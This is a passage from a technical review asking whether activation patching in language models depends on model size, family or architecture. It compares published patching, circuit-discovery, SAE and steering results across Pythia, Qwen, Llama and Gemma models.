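- It gives the city in the source story, so the patch carried over a finished answer.
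- It gives the city in the target story, so the patch carried over the question and the model applied it to the text in front of it.

In Pythia-2.8B, patching had three different effects depending on the layer. Patches before layer 13 did not change the answer, and patches after layer 27 mostly made the model give the source prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. Damage to the model or a general push towards answer-like words could not easily produce this result, because the right word depends on the question in one prompt and the story in the other.

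Request-patching worked in every model, including GPT-2 small, which answered the simplest questions with 100% accuracy. In every model that could do one version of the question-answering task, the layers where it worked were between about 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Across all tasks, patching reached at least 70% of the probability that the unpatched model gave to correct answers in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The 106 include only combinations where the model was already more than 70% accurate, so small models were excluded from the harder tasks before any patching.

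Variengien and Winsor show the eight combinations that fell short in a heat map, but in the text they describe only one group of failures, which is large models completing patterns of random letters. If patching required a minimum model size, we would expect small models to fail instead. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough attention heads to do both steps of this easy task in the same layers, which leaves no layer where the request exists on its own, but they did not test this explanation.

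They also used the patch to protect models from misleading text. They inserted a distractor into the story that made the model name the wrong city, then copied in the state from a single clean prompt with the same question. Accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410M and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B, so a whole-state patch corrected most of the smaller model's answers. The figures don't measure an effect of size, because the two models faced different distractors, each chosen to fool that model.

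Chen and colleagues patched layer 2 of the same 2.8-billion-parameter model, also at the last token. In the retrieval task, copying the entire state at that layer and token would not have changed the answer. Word problems may differ from stories, but this is a reason to doubt that the layer-2 state contained much about how to solve the problem.

### The drop at 70 million parameters

Pythia-70M was not among those 18 models, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of five Pythia sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task is pure copying. A prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth word.

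To find out whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, the researchers counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text and sorted the tokens into frequency bands, from rare to very common. All the words in each prompt came from the same band.

For the patching test, they copied the state at the last token from one prompt into another with a different answer. They scored the patches by IIA, here the share that produced the source prompt's answer. It hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band: the difference was at most 0.004 in every model. Size seemed to matter a good deal more:

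| Model | Accuracy without patching, by band | IIA at the best layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30–67% | 0.47 | 5 | 5 |
| 160M | 93–98% | 0.96 | 11 | 11 |
| 410M | 98–99% | 0.98 | 23 | 23 |
| 1.0B | 98–99% | 0.99 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.4B | 96–99% | 0.97 | 21 | 23 |

The jump from 0.47 to 0.96 between 70 and 160 million parameters also appears in the accuracy column, so it may not be a threshold for patching. On prompt pairs that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested both ways, Pythia-70M scored 0.28 with the patch and 0.27 without it, so the patch transferred about as many right answers as the model produced on its own.

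The last two columns weaken the result further. Layers are numbered from 0, so the best layer in the three smallest models is the last one. After that layer, the model only converts the vector to logits. Copying the final token's vector there therefore reproduces the source run's output in any model, even an untrained one, and the score measures only how often the source run was right. The peak scores for these three models are therefore not evidence that patching works in them, nor is Pythia-70M's low score evidence that it fails.

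The layers before the peak are more informative. Patches at layers 0 to 2 never produced the source's answer in any of the five models. This is expected, because the copied state does not yet contain the answer, and the later layers try to retrieve it from the target prompt, where it doesn't occur. In the four larger models, the score then rose from at most 0.06 to at least 0.73 within two to seven layers. In Pythia-1.0B and 1.4B, two layers still ran after the peak, so the patch transferred an answer through further computation. In Pythia-70M, only layers 3 and 4 could show the same thing, and their scores appear only in a chart.

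A subspace patch, with directions learned by a version of DAS, scored a perfect 1.0 in all five models. In Pythia-70M it needed only about 30 of the 512 dimensions. But patching part of the state scored far higher here than patching all of it, and Tanyel and Ayvaz traced this kind of excess partly to how DAS is trained, so the score is weak evidence that the small model stores the answer in those directions.

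### Patching single connections

The circuits in the same study are better evidence about Pythia-70M. Bayat Makou and colleagues found them with ACDC, an automated method that patches each connection between a model's components in turn, using its activation from a corrupted prompt. If the patch barely changes the output, ACDC removes the connection, and the remaining connections form the circuit. The researchers ran ACDC on a subject–verb agreement task, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", and on the copying task, where the corrupted prompt has random words in place of the repeated five.

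| Model | Connections in the model | Kept for copying | Accuracy the copying circuit retains | Kept for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 409 (31%) | 84% | 30 (2%) |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,407 (12%) | 96% | 99 (0.9%) |
| 410M | 80,581 | 3,581 (4%) | 98% | 133 (0.2%) |
| 1.0B | 10,009 | 915 (9%) | 94% | 151 (1.5%) |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 (3%) | 90% | 386 (0.5%) |

How well patching localises in Pythia-70M depends on the task. The circuit for the copying task takes up nearly a third of the model, but the same method found a circuit for the agreement task with about 2% of the connections. Across the five models, the agreement circuits kept 90–94% of the original accuracy on average. The percentages depend on the model's design as well as its size. Pythia-1.0B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, so a circuit with a quarter as many connections takes up twice the share.

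The copying circuits, including the 15 from Pythia-70M, passed two further tests. Each circuit did better than all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Corrupting a circuit's connections while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six.

Patching found more consistent circuits in the smaller model. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted each circuit three times, using new prompts from the same band each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.79 in Pythia-70M and 0.38 in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits that take up more of a model overlap more by chance, but random sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.18 and 0.01, respectively. The circuits from Pythia-1.4B still performed equally well on one another's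 prompts. The authors conclude that a model can contain many circuits that do the same job, and that ACDC picks one of them somewhat arbitrarily.

Variengien and Winsor found a similar problem in Pythia-2.8B. They listed the components that contributed most to the answer on each prompt, and on average only 18% were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when they repeated the measurement on a single prompt. Some attention heads helped retrieve only one particular city, such as Cusco. At this size, copying a whole state gave clean results, while patching individual components identified a different set of important components for each prompt.

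The rules for scoring a circuit can also favour large models. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this lenient rule to the connections that all the bands shared, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. Under the lenient rule alone, the bigger model would appear to have a large advantage, although the smaller model does better under the strict rule.

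They also applied the method to much smaller networks, with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, which they had trained on an artificial task. A token at the start of each prompt told the network either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing. Separate experiments had already confirmed that the two rules used different components in the six networks they tested, and the patching method detected the difference in all six. These networks were trained on a single task and are not general language models, so the result applies to the technique more than to small language models. But it does show that patching doesn't need a large network to tell two mechanisms apart.

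### SAE features in Pythia-70M

The threshold might still hold for SAE features, which Chen and colleagues patched instead of whole states or connections. Small models might pack their features too tightly for an SAE to separate them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests this, because one of the two models in its main experiments was Pythia-70M.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a singular or plural subject. For each feature, the paper used gradients to estimate how much the model's choice of verb would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt. It then kept the features with the largest effects and replaced the others with their average values. A small set of features accounted for most of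 the model's behaviour, while it took far more individual neurons to account for as much. In another experiment, the paper removed gender-related features from a classifier that guessed people's professions from Pythia-70M's activations, and the classifier then relied less on gender.

So interventions on SAE features do not always fail in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of Chen and colleagues' experiment, which may explain the different results. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate part of the computation, so encoding and decoding did not damage the model's states. They also used features from every layer, used the same SAE to match features between the two prompts, and compared a right answer with a wrong one.

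The two studies still don't test exactly the same thing. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of swapping features and confirmed the circuit by replacing the features outside it with their averages. They did not copy a block of features into a new run and check whether the answer improved. Their result shows that Pythia-70M has SAE features with specific, predictable effects on grammar, but not whether it has any that would help with a word problem.

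### Whether the tasks are too easy

Defenders of a size threshold can reply that all these tasks are simpler than multi-step arithmetic. Copying a word, making a verb agree and finding a city in a story each take one or a few short operations. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because they were "simple and feasible for even the smaller models". A small model might carry out such operations in a way that patching can detect, but do nothing comparable on a problem with three or four steps.

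The reply is right that none of these studies patches a small model while it solves a multi-step problem. The closest is a task that Variengien and Winsor modelled on the GSM8K word problems. The prompt describes some coloured pencils and begins a solution, and the model has to fill in the number of green ones. The model only has to find that number in the text, not calculate it. The task with the war years does require comparing numbers, and Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million parameters up learned it at roughly the same rate. Numbers themselves are evidently not the obstacle, but the comparison takes only one step.

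However, the reply changes the original claim. If patching works in GPT-2 small for names and in Pythia-70M for verbs, then the size at which it starts to work depends on the task, and patching has no general size threshold. To defend such a threshold, someone would have to find a task that a small model and a larger model both solve, but on which patching works only in the larger one. None of the studies above reports such a case.

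A more promising version of the reply concerns depth. The indirect-object circuit needs several operations in a fixed order, each in a later layer than the one before. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so if a problem needs more than six successive operations before the model writes anything, the model can't complete them and there is no finished result to copy. This would limit small models, but the limit would depend on the number of layers, not the number of parameters. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1.0B has 16, so as problems require more steps, patching should fail in the larger model first.

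## The case that model family and architecture matter more than size

A researcher who compares a small model from one developer with a large model from another changes the training text, the tokenizer, the design of the attention heads and the ratio of layers to width along with the size. The two models may also differ in post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text, such as training to follow instructions. If patching works only in the large model, any of these differences could be the reason. Some researchers go further and argue that family and architecture affect a model's internal workings more than size does. If they are right, a parameter threshold found in one family would be weak evidence about another.

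Model family can't explain the contrast that Chen and colleagues found, because both of their models belong to the Pythia family. But even if patching starts to work somewhere between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia, it could start at a different size in Qwen or Llama.

### How the choice of models can decide the result

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, patched models that had got a question wrong because of small errors in the text, such as typos or misread characters. They copied states from a run on the clean question into a run on the damaged one. Before relying on patches to single layers, they copied the clean states at all layers, and they treated a model's patching results as reliable only if this corrected at least 80% of the wrong answers.

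| Model | Parameters | Wrong answers corrected | Reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 67% | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 90% | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 60% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 85% | Yes |

If a researcher had tested only two of these models, the apparent effect of size would have depended on which two. Qwen2.5-7B fails and Llama-3-8B passes, which looks like a threshold between 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B passes and the larger Gemma-2-9B fails, which looks like the reverse. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B both pass, so size seems to make no difference. Of the ten possible pairs, three suggest a threshold, three suggest the reverse, and four suggest no effect.

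Only one of the ten pairs comes from a single family, and its larger model scores higher (85% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-7B). But the 14B score is based on at most 84 questions, so its margin of error is at least 8 points in either direction. Patching in random noise also corrected 20.5% of the 14B model's wrong answers, so the size of the real effect is uncertain.

The tokenizer may explain part of the variation. Copying every state should reproduce the clean answer in any model, as Tanyel and Ayvaz proved for prompts of equal length. But a typo often changes the number of tokens, so the states in the two runs no longer line up. How often this happens depends on the tokenizer, which varies by model family.

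Labiosa and colleagues also provide one of the few measurements that allow a direct comparison of the effects of size and family. At each layer, they measured how far errors in the text turned the model's state away from its clean direction. They then divided the average for the deepest third of the layers by the average for the shallowest third. A ratio above 1 means the disturbance grows as it passes through the model.

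In the Qwen2.5 models, the ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. In two Llama models from different releases, it was 2.08 at 1 billion and 5.29 at 8 billion. The ninefold increase in size within the Qwen family multiplied the ratio by 2.6, a larger effect than switching from Qwen to Llama at 7 to 8 billion parameters, which multiplied it by 1.8.

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, however, between about a fifth and three-fifths of the disturbance had disappeared by the final layer. Both models fall within the range of sizes where the disturbance grows in Qwen and Llama, so you can't predict from size alone whether it will grow or shrink.

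### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, proposes that the architectural feature that matters is the design of the attention heads. An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to determine where to attend, then collects the values from those positions. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model generates text.

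If a layer has h query heads and n shared sets of keys and values, each set serves h/n heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 shared sets per layer, so six heads use each set. In the 0.5B and 7B models, seven heads use each set.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: indirect object identification, continuing a repeated pair of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh deleted attention heads by setting their values to zero, starting with the most important, and counted how many deletions it took to remove 80% of the model's performance. A low count means the task depends on few heads.

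| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers only facts that all three models in a family could recall. Pythia-160M's entry for repeated tokens means little, because the model did worse than chance on that task before any deletions. The other figures differ far more between the families than within them. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are almost the same size, but breaking factual recall took 50 deletions in the first and one in the second. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does.

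The experiment can't support that conclusion, because every model with grouped-query attention is a Qwen model and every model with multi-head attention is a Pythia model. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges this and notes that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. The factual prompts also differed, since the Qwen models received questions and the Pythia models received sentences to complete.

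The counts are also hard to compare because one deletion removes more of a layer's attention in Qwen than in Pythia. In the Qwen models, deleting a shared value disables six or seven query heads. That is half of a layer's attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas one deletion in Pythia-1.4B removes a sixteenth. A task that depended on six heads could therefore take six deletions in Pythia and one in Qwen. In Venkatesh's ranking of heads for indirect objects, the five highest-scoring heads in each Qwen model all belong to the same shared set, so the ranking probably lists the same deletion five times.

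It is also unclear what the deletion damaged in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. Each model's most important shared set was in the first layer, and it was the same set for indirect objects as for facts. Tracking names in a sentence and recalling a capital city are quite different tasks, so a component that both depend on may do basic processing that the model needs for almost any text. As a control, Venkatesh deleted a random head from the middle of the model, which did no harm. A better test would be to check whether deleting the first-layer set also ruins the model's predictions on unrelated text.

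Deletion also differs from patching. A patch can copy the output of a single query head even in a model with grouped-query attention, because each head still has its own attention pattern and output. The grouping restricts only patches to keys and values, which several query heads share. Venkatesh's results are therefore a reason to check which unit a patch replaces, but they don't show that patching gives more localised results in Qwen.

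Size also has effects within Venkatesh's two families. Deleting all the attention heads in the first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh describes this as a sudden transition with size and writes that the 0.5B model needed eight deletions where the larger ones needed one. But the paper's results table lists one deletion for all three. When each Pythia model was tested on all the facts it knew, rather than only those the family shared, the number of deletions needed fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4.

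### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between families, using activation patching itself. The researchers gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six answered at least 98% correctly, so differences in ability do not distort this comparison as they do many others of this kind. Swapping the two numbers changed the correct answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, and scored each patch by the rescaled logit difference, where 1 means full restoration.

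| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads seemed to create the answer. The researchers plotted each state along its two main directions of variation. The "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before the layer with the strongest heads and formed separate groups after it. In Llama and Gemma, the groups were at least partly separate before the strongest head's layer. They had separated by layer 13 in Llama, where the strongest head was in layer 15, and by layer 18 in Gemma, where it was in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, and that Llama and Gemma spread the computation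 over many heads.

The plots support an earlier separation in Llama and Gemma, but the patching scores support only part of the conclusion. Gemma's three strongest heads have nearly equal scores, as we would expect if the work is spread out. But Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B, so by this measure Llama's circuit is more concentrated than Qwen's. Bhardia and colleagues traced the connections between heads only in the Qwen models because, they said, no small set of heads stood out in the others, but Llama's scores give little reason to exclude it.

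The two exceptions are also the two largest models in the study, and the only two listed as instruction-tuned. The results fit the idea that circuits become more spread out above about 7 billion parameters just as well as they fit a difference between families. Testing a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Llama or Gemma model with 2 or 3 billion would help separate the effects of size and family.

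This study also shows how a tokenizer can change what a patch copies. Patching the full state had an effect at the start of each number. The second number began at position 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma but at position 7 in Llama, so Llama's tokenizer must have split the four-digit number before it into two fewer tokens. A patch at "the first digit" in Qwen copies the state of one digit, while the same patch in Llama probably copies the state of a token that contains several digits. The models would respond differently to such a patch even if they compared numbers in the same way.

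### Task vectors and function vectors in 36 models

Most of these studies cover only five or six models. *Steering off Course* tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used 11 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, the capital of a country or the French for an English word. The aim was to get a model to do a task without examples in the prompt, by giving it an internal state that stands in for them.

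The study tried two ways of doing this. The first uses a task vector, which is the model's state at one layer after a prompt with five examples. The researcher puts it in place of the state at the same layer in the prompt without examples, which is close to an ordinary whole-state patch. The second uses a function vector, which is a sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The researcher adds this vector to the model's state, so the method is a form of steering.

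Task vectors reached at least 90% of five-shot accuracy in only 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with standard settings, and in 52% after a search over the vector's strength and the number of heads. Many of the apparent failures thus came from settings that didn't suit the model. In Mistral-7B, for example, a function vector for capital cities had no effect until it used about 10% of the model's heads, and it kept improving until it used half of them. Researchers who tune their settings on a large model and then apply them to a small one could mistake a poor fit for an effect of size.

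The researchers looked for architectural features that might explain the differences, including the numbers of layers, attention heads and shared key–value sets, but found no clear pattern. This is some evidence against a general role for grouped-query attention, although they measured how well a vector worked rather than how concentrated a circuit was. They did not control for training data or optimisation, so other differences between the models could still hide the effect of a single architectural feature.

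The only sign of an effect of size was that task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. But all seven belong to the Llama and Qwen families, while the smaller models also include Pythia, GPT-J, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo and Amber. The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about a threshold within the range that Chen and colleagues compared.

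Pairs of models with the same size and architecture but different post-training give stronger evidence that something other than size matters. Post-training made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. If a researcher compared a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one, post-training alone could make patching look more effective in the large model with function vectors and less effective with task vectors.

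### Llama and Gemma at similar sizes

Comparing models of nearly the same size is another way to test the effect of family. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Nadaf used a simpler method to compute the vectors, subtracting a model's average state after prompts without examples from its average state after prompts with 15 examples. The experiment covered 12 tasks, each with eight wordings.

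The largest difference was on a task where the model has to name the category something belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog". Steering with the function vector gave 90% accuracy in base Gemma and 8.5% in base Llama, although Gemma is only slightly larger. A study of only these two models would have seemed to show a sharp threshold between 8 and 9 billion parameters.

A difference between families need not come from architecture, though. Steering tended to succeed on tasks that the model could already do to some extent without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 in the six models. Nadaf takes this to mean that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones. Instruction tuning also raised steering accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral, without changing their size. The gap on the category task may therefore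 reflect what the base Llama model had learned to do with such prompts more than its architecture.

The families also differed in what happened inside the model after successful steering. Nadaf used the logit lens, which converts the states at intermediate layers directly into scores for tokens, and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, on a task about the colours of objects, it was there in 1% of cases before steering and 92% after. In Llama and Gemma, on tasks where the answer was unreadable before steering, it mostly stayed unreadable, even though the final answer was usually right. A researcher who judged steering by its effect on intermediate layers would conclude that it worked in Mistral and failed in the other two.

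Nadaf also patched states between runs steered with vectors from different wordings of a task. Average recovery over all layers was 0.28 in the base version of Llama and 0.30 in the instruction-tuned one, but 0.21 and 0.10 in the two versions of Gemma. Recovery was lower in Gemma even though its instruction-tuned version was easier to steer. Nadaf suggests that function vectors act at a few specific layers in Llama and over many layers in Gemma.

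A difference in depth could explain part of this more simply. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. If a patch worked at the same number of layers in both, Gemma's average over layers would be 32/42, or 76%, of Llama's. That would be 0.21 for the base models, which is what Nadaf found, but 0.22 for the instruction-tuned models, which is more than twice the actual figure, so some of the difference remains unexplained. Averages over layers are a poor way to compare models of different depths, even within the same family.

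### Two thresholds from outside patching

Researchers have reported that some other properties of language models change suddenly with size, which makes a size threshold for patching seem more plausible. However, two of the best-defined examples depend heavily on which models the researchers compared.

In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested 23 models from six families with chain-of-thought prompts and reported a "critical parameter threshold" of about 1.6 billion for reasoning. On five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 20%, the score jumped from 19.6% in GPT-2 XL to 43% in Stable LM 2. Stable LM 2 has only about 7% more parameters than GPT-2 XL (1.64 billion versus 1.54 billion).

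The jump coincides with a change of model family. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, while Stable LM 2 dates from 2024 and was trained on a broad mix of web pages, code and mathematics. Five years of changes in data and design are a much more likely cause of the jump than the 7% difference in size between the two models. The OpenELM models, which belong to another family, did not follow the pattern even though the largest has 3 billion parameters.

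The results on formal logic contradict a general threshold more directly. For proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta place the change between GPT-2 large (762 million parameters), which scored 0%, and an OpenELM model (1.1 billion), which scored 53%. But two models much smaller than GPT-2 large also outscored it. An OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 41%, and SmolLM2, with 135 million, scored 19%. The GPT-2 models received only three worked examples because longer prompts would not fit, while all the others received eight.

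Training can move a model past the supposed threshold without making it larger. Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned six small models on 1,800 worked examples of the same kinds of proof. On proof by contradiction, this raised OpenELM-270M from 3% to 46%, about twice the 22% that a version of Stable LM 2 scored without such training, but SmolLM2-135M fell from 3% to 0%. The same number of parameters can evidently support very different levels of reasoning ability, and therefore provide different amounts of information for a patch to transfer.

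The other threshold concerns outlier features, a few dimensions of the residual stream with far larger values than the rest. They matter for compressing models because storing them at low precision causes large errors. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) counted a dimension as an outlier if its value reached 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the tokens. They found that outliers suddenly became coordinated across layers at about 6.7 billion parameters. This changes the model's internal states, so it could plausibly affect patching.

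The same researchers also found that outliers track how well a model predicts text, and the change is much less abrupt when plotted against that than when plotted against size. Newer models don't show the jump at all. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average outlier affects 30% to 35% of the layers, with no trend by size, at least on a small sample of text. Developers changed both the architecture and the training data between 2022 and the release of Qwen3, so it is unclear which change removed the jump. But parameter count alone can't explain the jump, because it is absent from the newer models.

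### Differences within a family

Comparing models from a single family removes the largest differences besides size, but developers often build the small members of a family differently from the large ones.

Developers may make a small model by pruning a large one, removing some of its layers or other components and training what remains. They may also use distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Either way, the small model may inherit internal structure that it would not have developed if trained from scratch, so a patch that works in it doesn't show that models of that size generally develop the structure themselves. *Steering off Course* singles out Gemma-2-9B, which Google trained by distillation, as behaving very differently from other models. When the researchers applied the logit lens to its early layers, one token already had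 a probability of almost 1.

Sharing embeddings lowers a model's parameter count. Some developers use one embedding table, instead of two, to convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to tokens. Pythia-70M has two separate tables, which account for about 51 million of its 70 million parameters. Sharing one table would reduce the model to about 45 million parameters without changing its layers. The same change would reduce Pythia-2.8B by less than 5%. If only the small models in a family share their embeddings, their parameter counts make them look smaller, relative to the large ones, than their layers are.

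The design of the attention heads can change as well. Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B have two shared key–value sets per layer, and Qwen2.5-7B has four. The OpenELM models with up to 1.1 billion parameters have heads with 64 dimensions each, while the 3-billion-parameter model has heads with 128, so copying one head's output copies twice as many numbers in the largest model. Post-training can also differ. The instruction-following version of SmolLM2's 1.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on a full dataset, but the two smaller ones were fine-tuned on only part of it.

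The Pythia series avoids most of these problems, but its training still differs with size. Every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the 70M model had roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 2.8B model had 107. Keeping that ratio constant would have meant training the larger models on far more text. No series can keep both the number of tokens and the tokens per parameter constant across model sizes.

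An effect of size is more convincing if it recurs in model families built in different ways. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps are the closest example, since they became more effective with size in both Pythia and LLaMA. Differences between the two families can't explain a trend within each one, although the larger models in both were probably also better at the task.

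## Whether representations become more separable with size

Patching might work better in larger models because their vectors are wider. A patch that changes one feature also disturbs any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Wider vectors leave more room between directions, so the same patch should have fewer unintended effects. This would help patches that copy selected features or directions, but it would matter much less for patches that copy a whole state, because they copy every feature together.

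### How much features overlap

According to the superposition hypothesis, a state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

state = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) sets out the usual version of the superposition hypothesis, in which a model has far more features than dimensions, only a few features are active at once, and the overlap between any two feature directions stays below a small limit. The overlap is the dot product of the two directions, each scaled to length 1, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

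The typical overlap between two random directions is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If we choose the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, its overlap with the other direction is the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which makes the typical size of a coordinate 1/√d.

Overlap matters because later layers have to pick out one feature from a state that contains many. Measuring the state along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. These contributions are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and k other features active at strength 1 add an error of about √(k/d). The table applies this to the Pythia models with k = 20.

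| Model | Width | Typical overlap of two features | Interference from 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.14 |
| 1.0B and 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

Interference falls steadily, with no sudden drop at any size. It falls by only a little more than half between the two models that Chen and colleagues compared. The calculation also predicts no difference between the 1.0B and 1.4B models, because they have the same width.

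By the same formula, a patch that changes 128 features by one unit each would also shift the reading of an unrelated feature by about 0.5 at width 512 and 0.22 at width 2,560. This side effect may partly explain why scores in Pythia-70M fell so far when Chen and colleagues copied more features.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the effect of width in small artificial networks. Each network had to compress as many as 10,240 features into a much narrower layer and reconstruct them. When the networks represented all the features with overlapping directions, the reconstruction error was inversely proportional to the layer's width, d. Random directions would give the same result, because the error depends on their squared overlap, which averages 1/d.

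Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models follow the same rule. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04 rather than exactly 1, so making a model five times as wide would reduce the error caused by limited width by a factor of 4.3 instead of 5. But Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured their overlap in the matrix that converts vectors to logits. Concepts in the middle layers, where researchers usually patch, could behave differently.

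### What a threshold would require

Something would have to make this gradual improvement sudden, and one possibility is that narrow models leave some features out. Liu and colleagues produced this in their networks by changing a training setting. The networks then represented the most frequent features well and did not represent the rest, so a rare feature appeared only once the layer was wide enough. A patch could not copy that feature in a narrower network. However, each feature would have its own threshold, and Liu and colleagues conclude that real language models let their features overlap instead of dropping some.

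A cut-off in the later layers could also make patching improve sharply with width. Suppose these layers treat a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, and the interference follows a bell curve. With 20 active features and 10,000 inactive ones, the model would wrongly treat about 57 features as present at width 512, 10 at width 768, 2 at width 1,024 and practically none at width 2,048. A patch that failed in the narrowest model could therefore succeed in the widest.

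But the width at which the errors disappear depends on how many features are active. With 80 active features instead of 20, there would be 57 errors at width 2,048. A text that activates more features would need a wider model, so even this mechanism doesn't produce a single width threshold for all tasks.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the directions of related features in real models are aligned rather than random, so that their overlap encodes how the concepts relate and lets the features share information.

 

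*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which a model may store in a shared set of dimensions because it needs to represent their order, such as Monday falling between Sunday and Tuesday. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference between them strengthens the signal.

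Extra width would reduce accidental overlap between representations, but not overlap that arises because the concepts are related. Patching experiments often swap closely related concepts, such as two cities or two numbers, so extra width may help them less than the calculation suggests.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers can mean several things when they call a concept separable. Take the question of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural:

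- A linear probe can read it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's state, so its success shows that the state contains the information.
- Its direction overlaps little with the directions of other concepts.
- Changing the state along that direction changes the verb from "is" to "are" and leaves the rest of the output alone.

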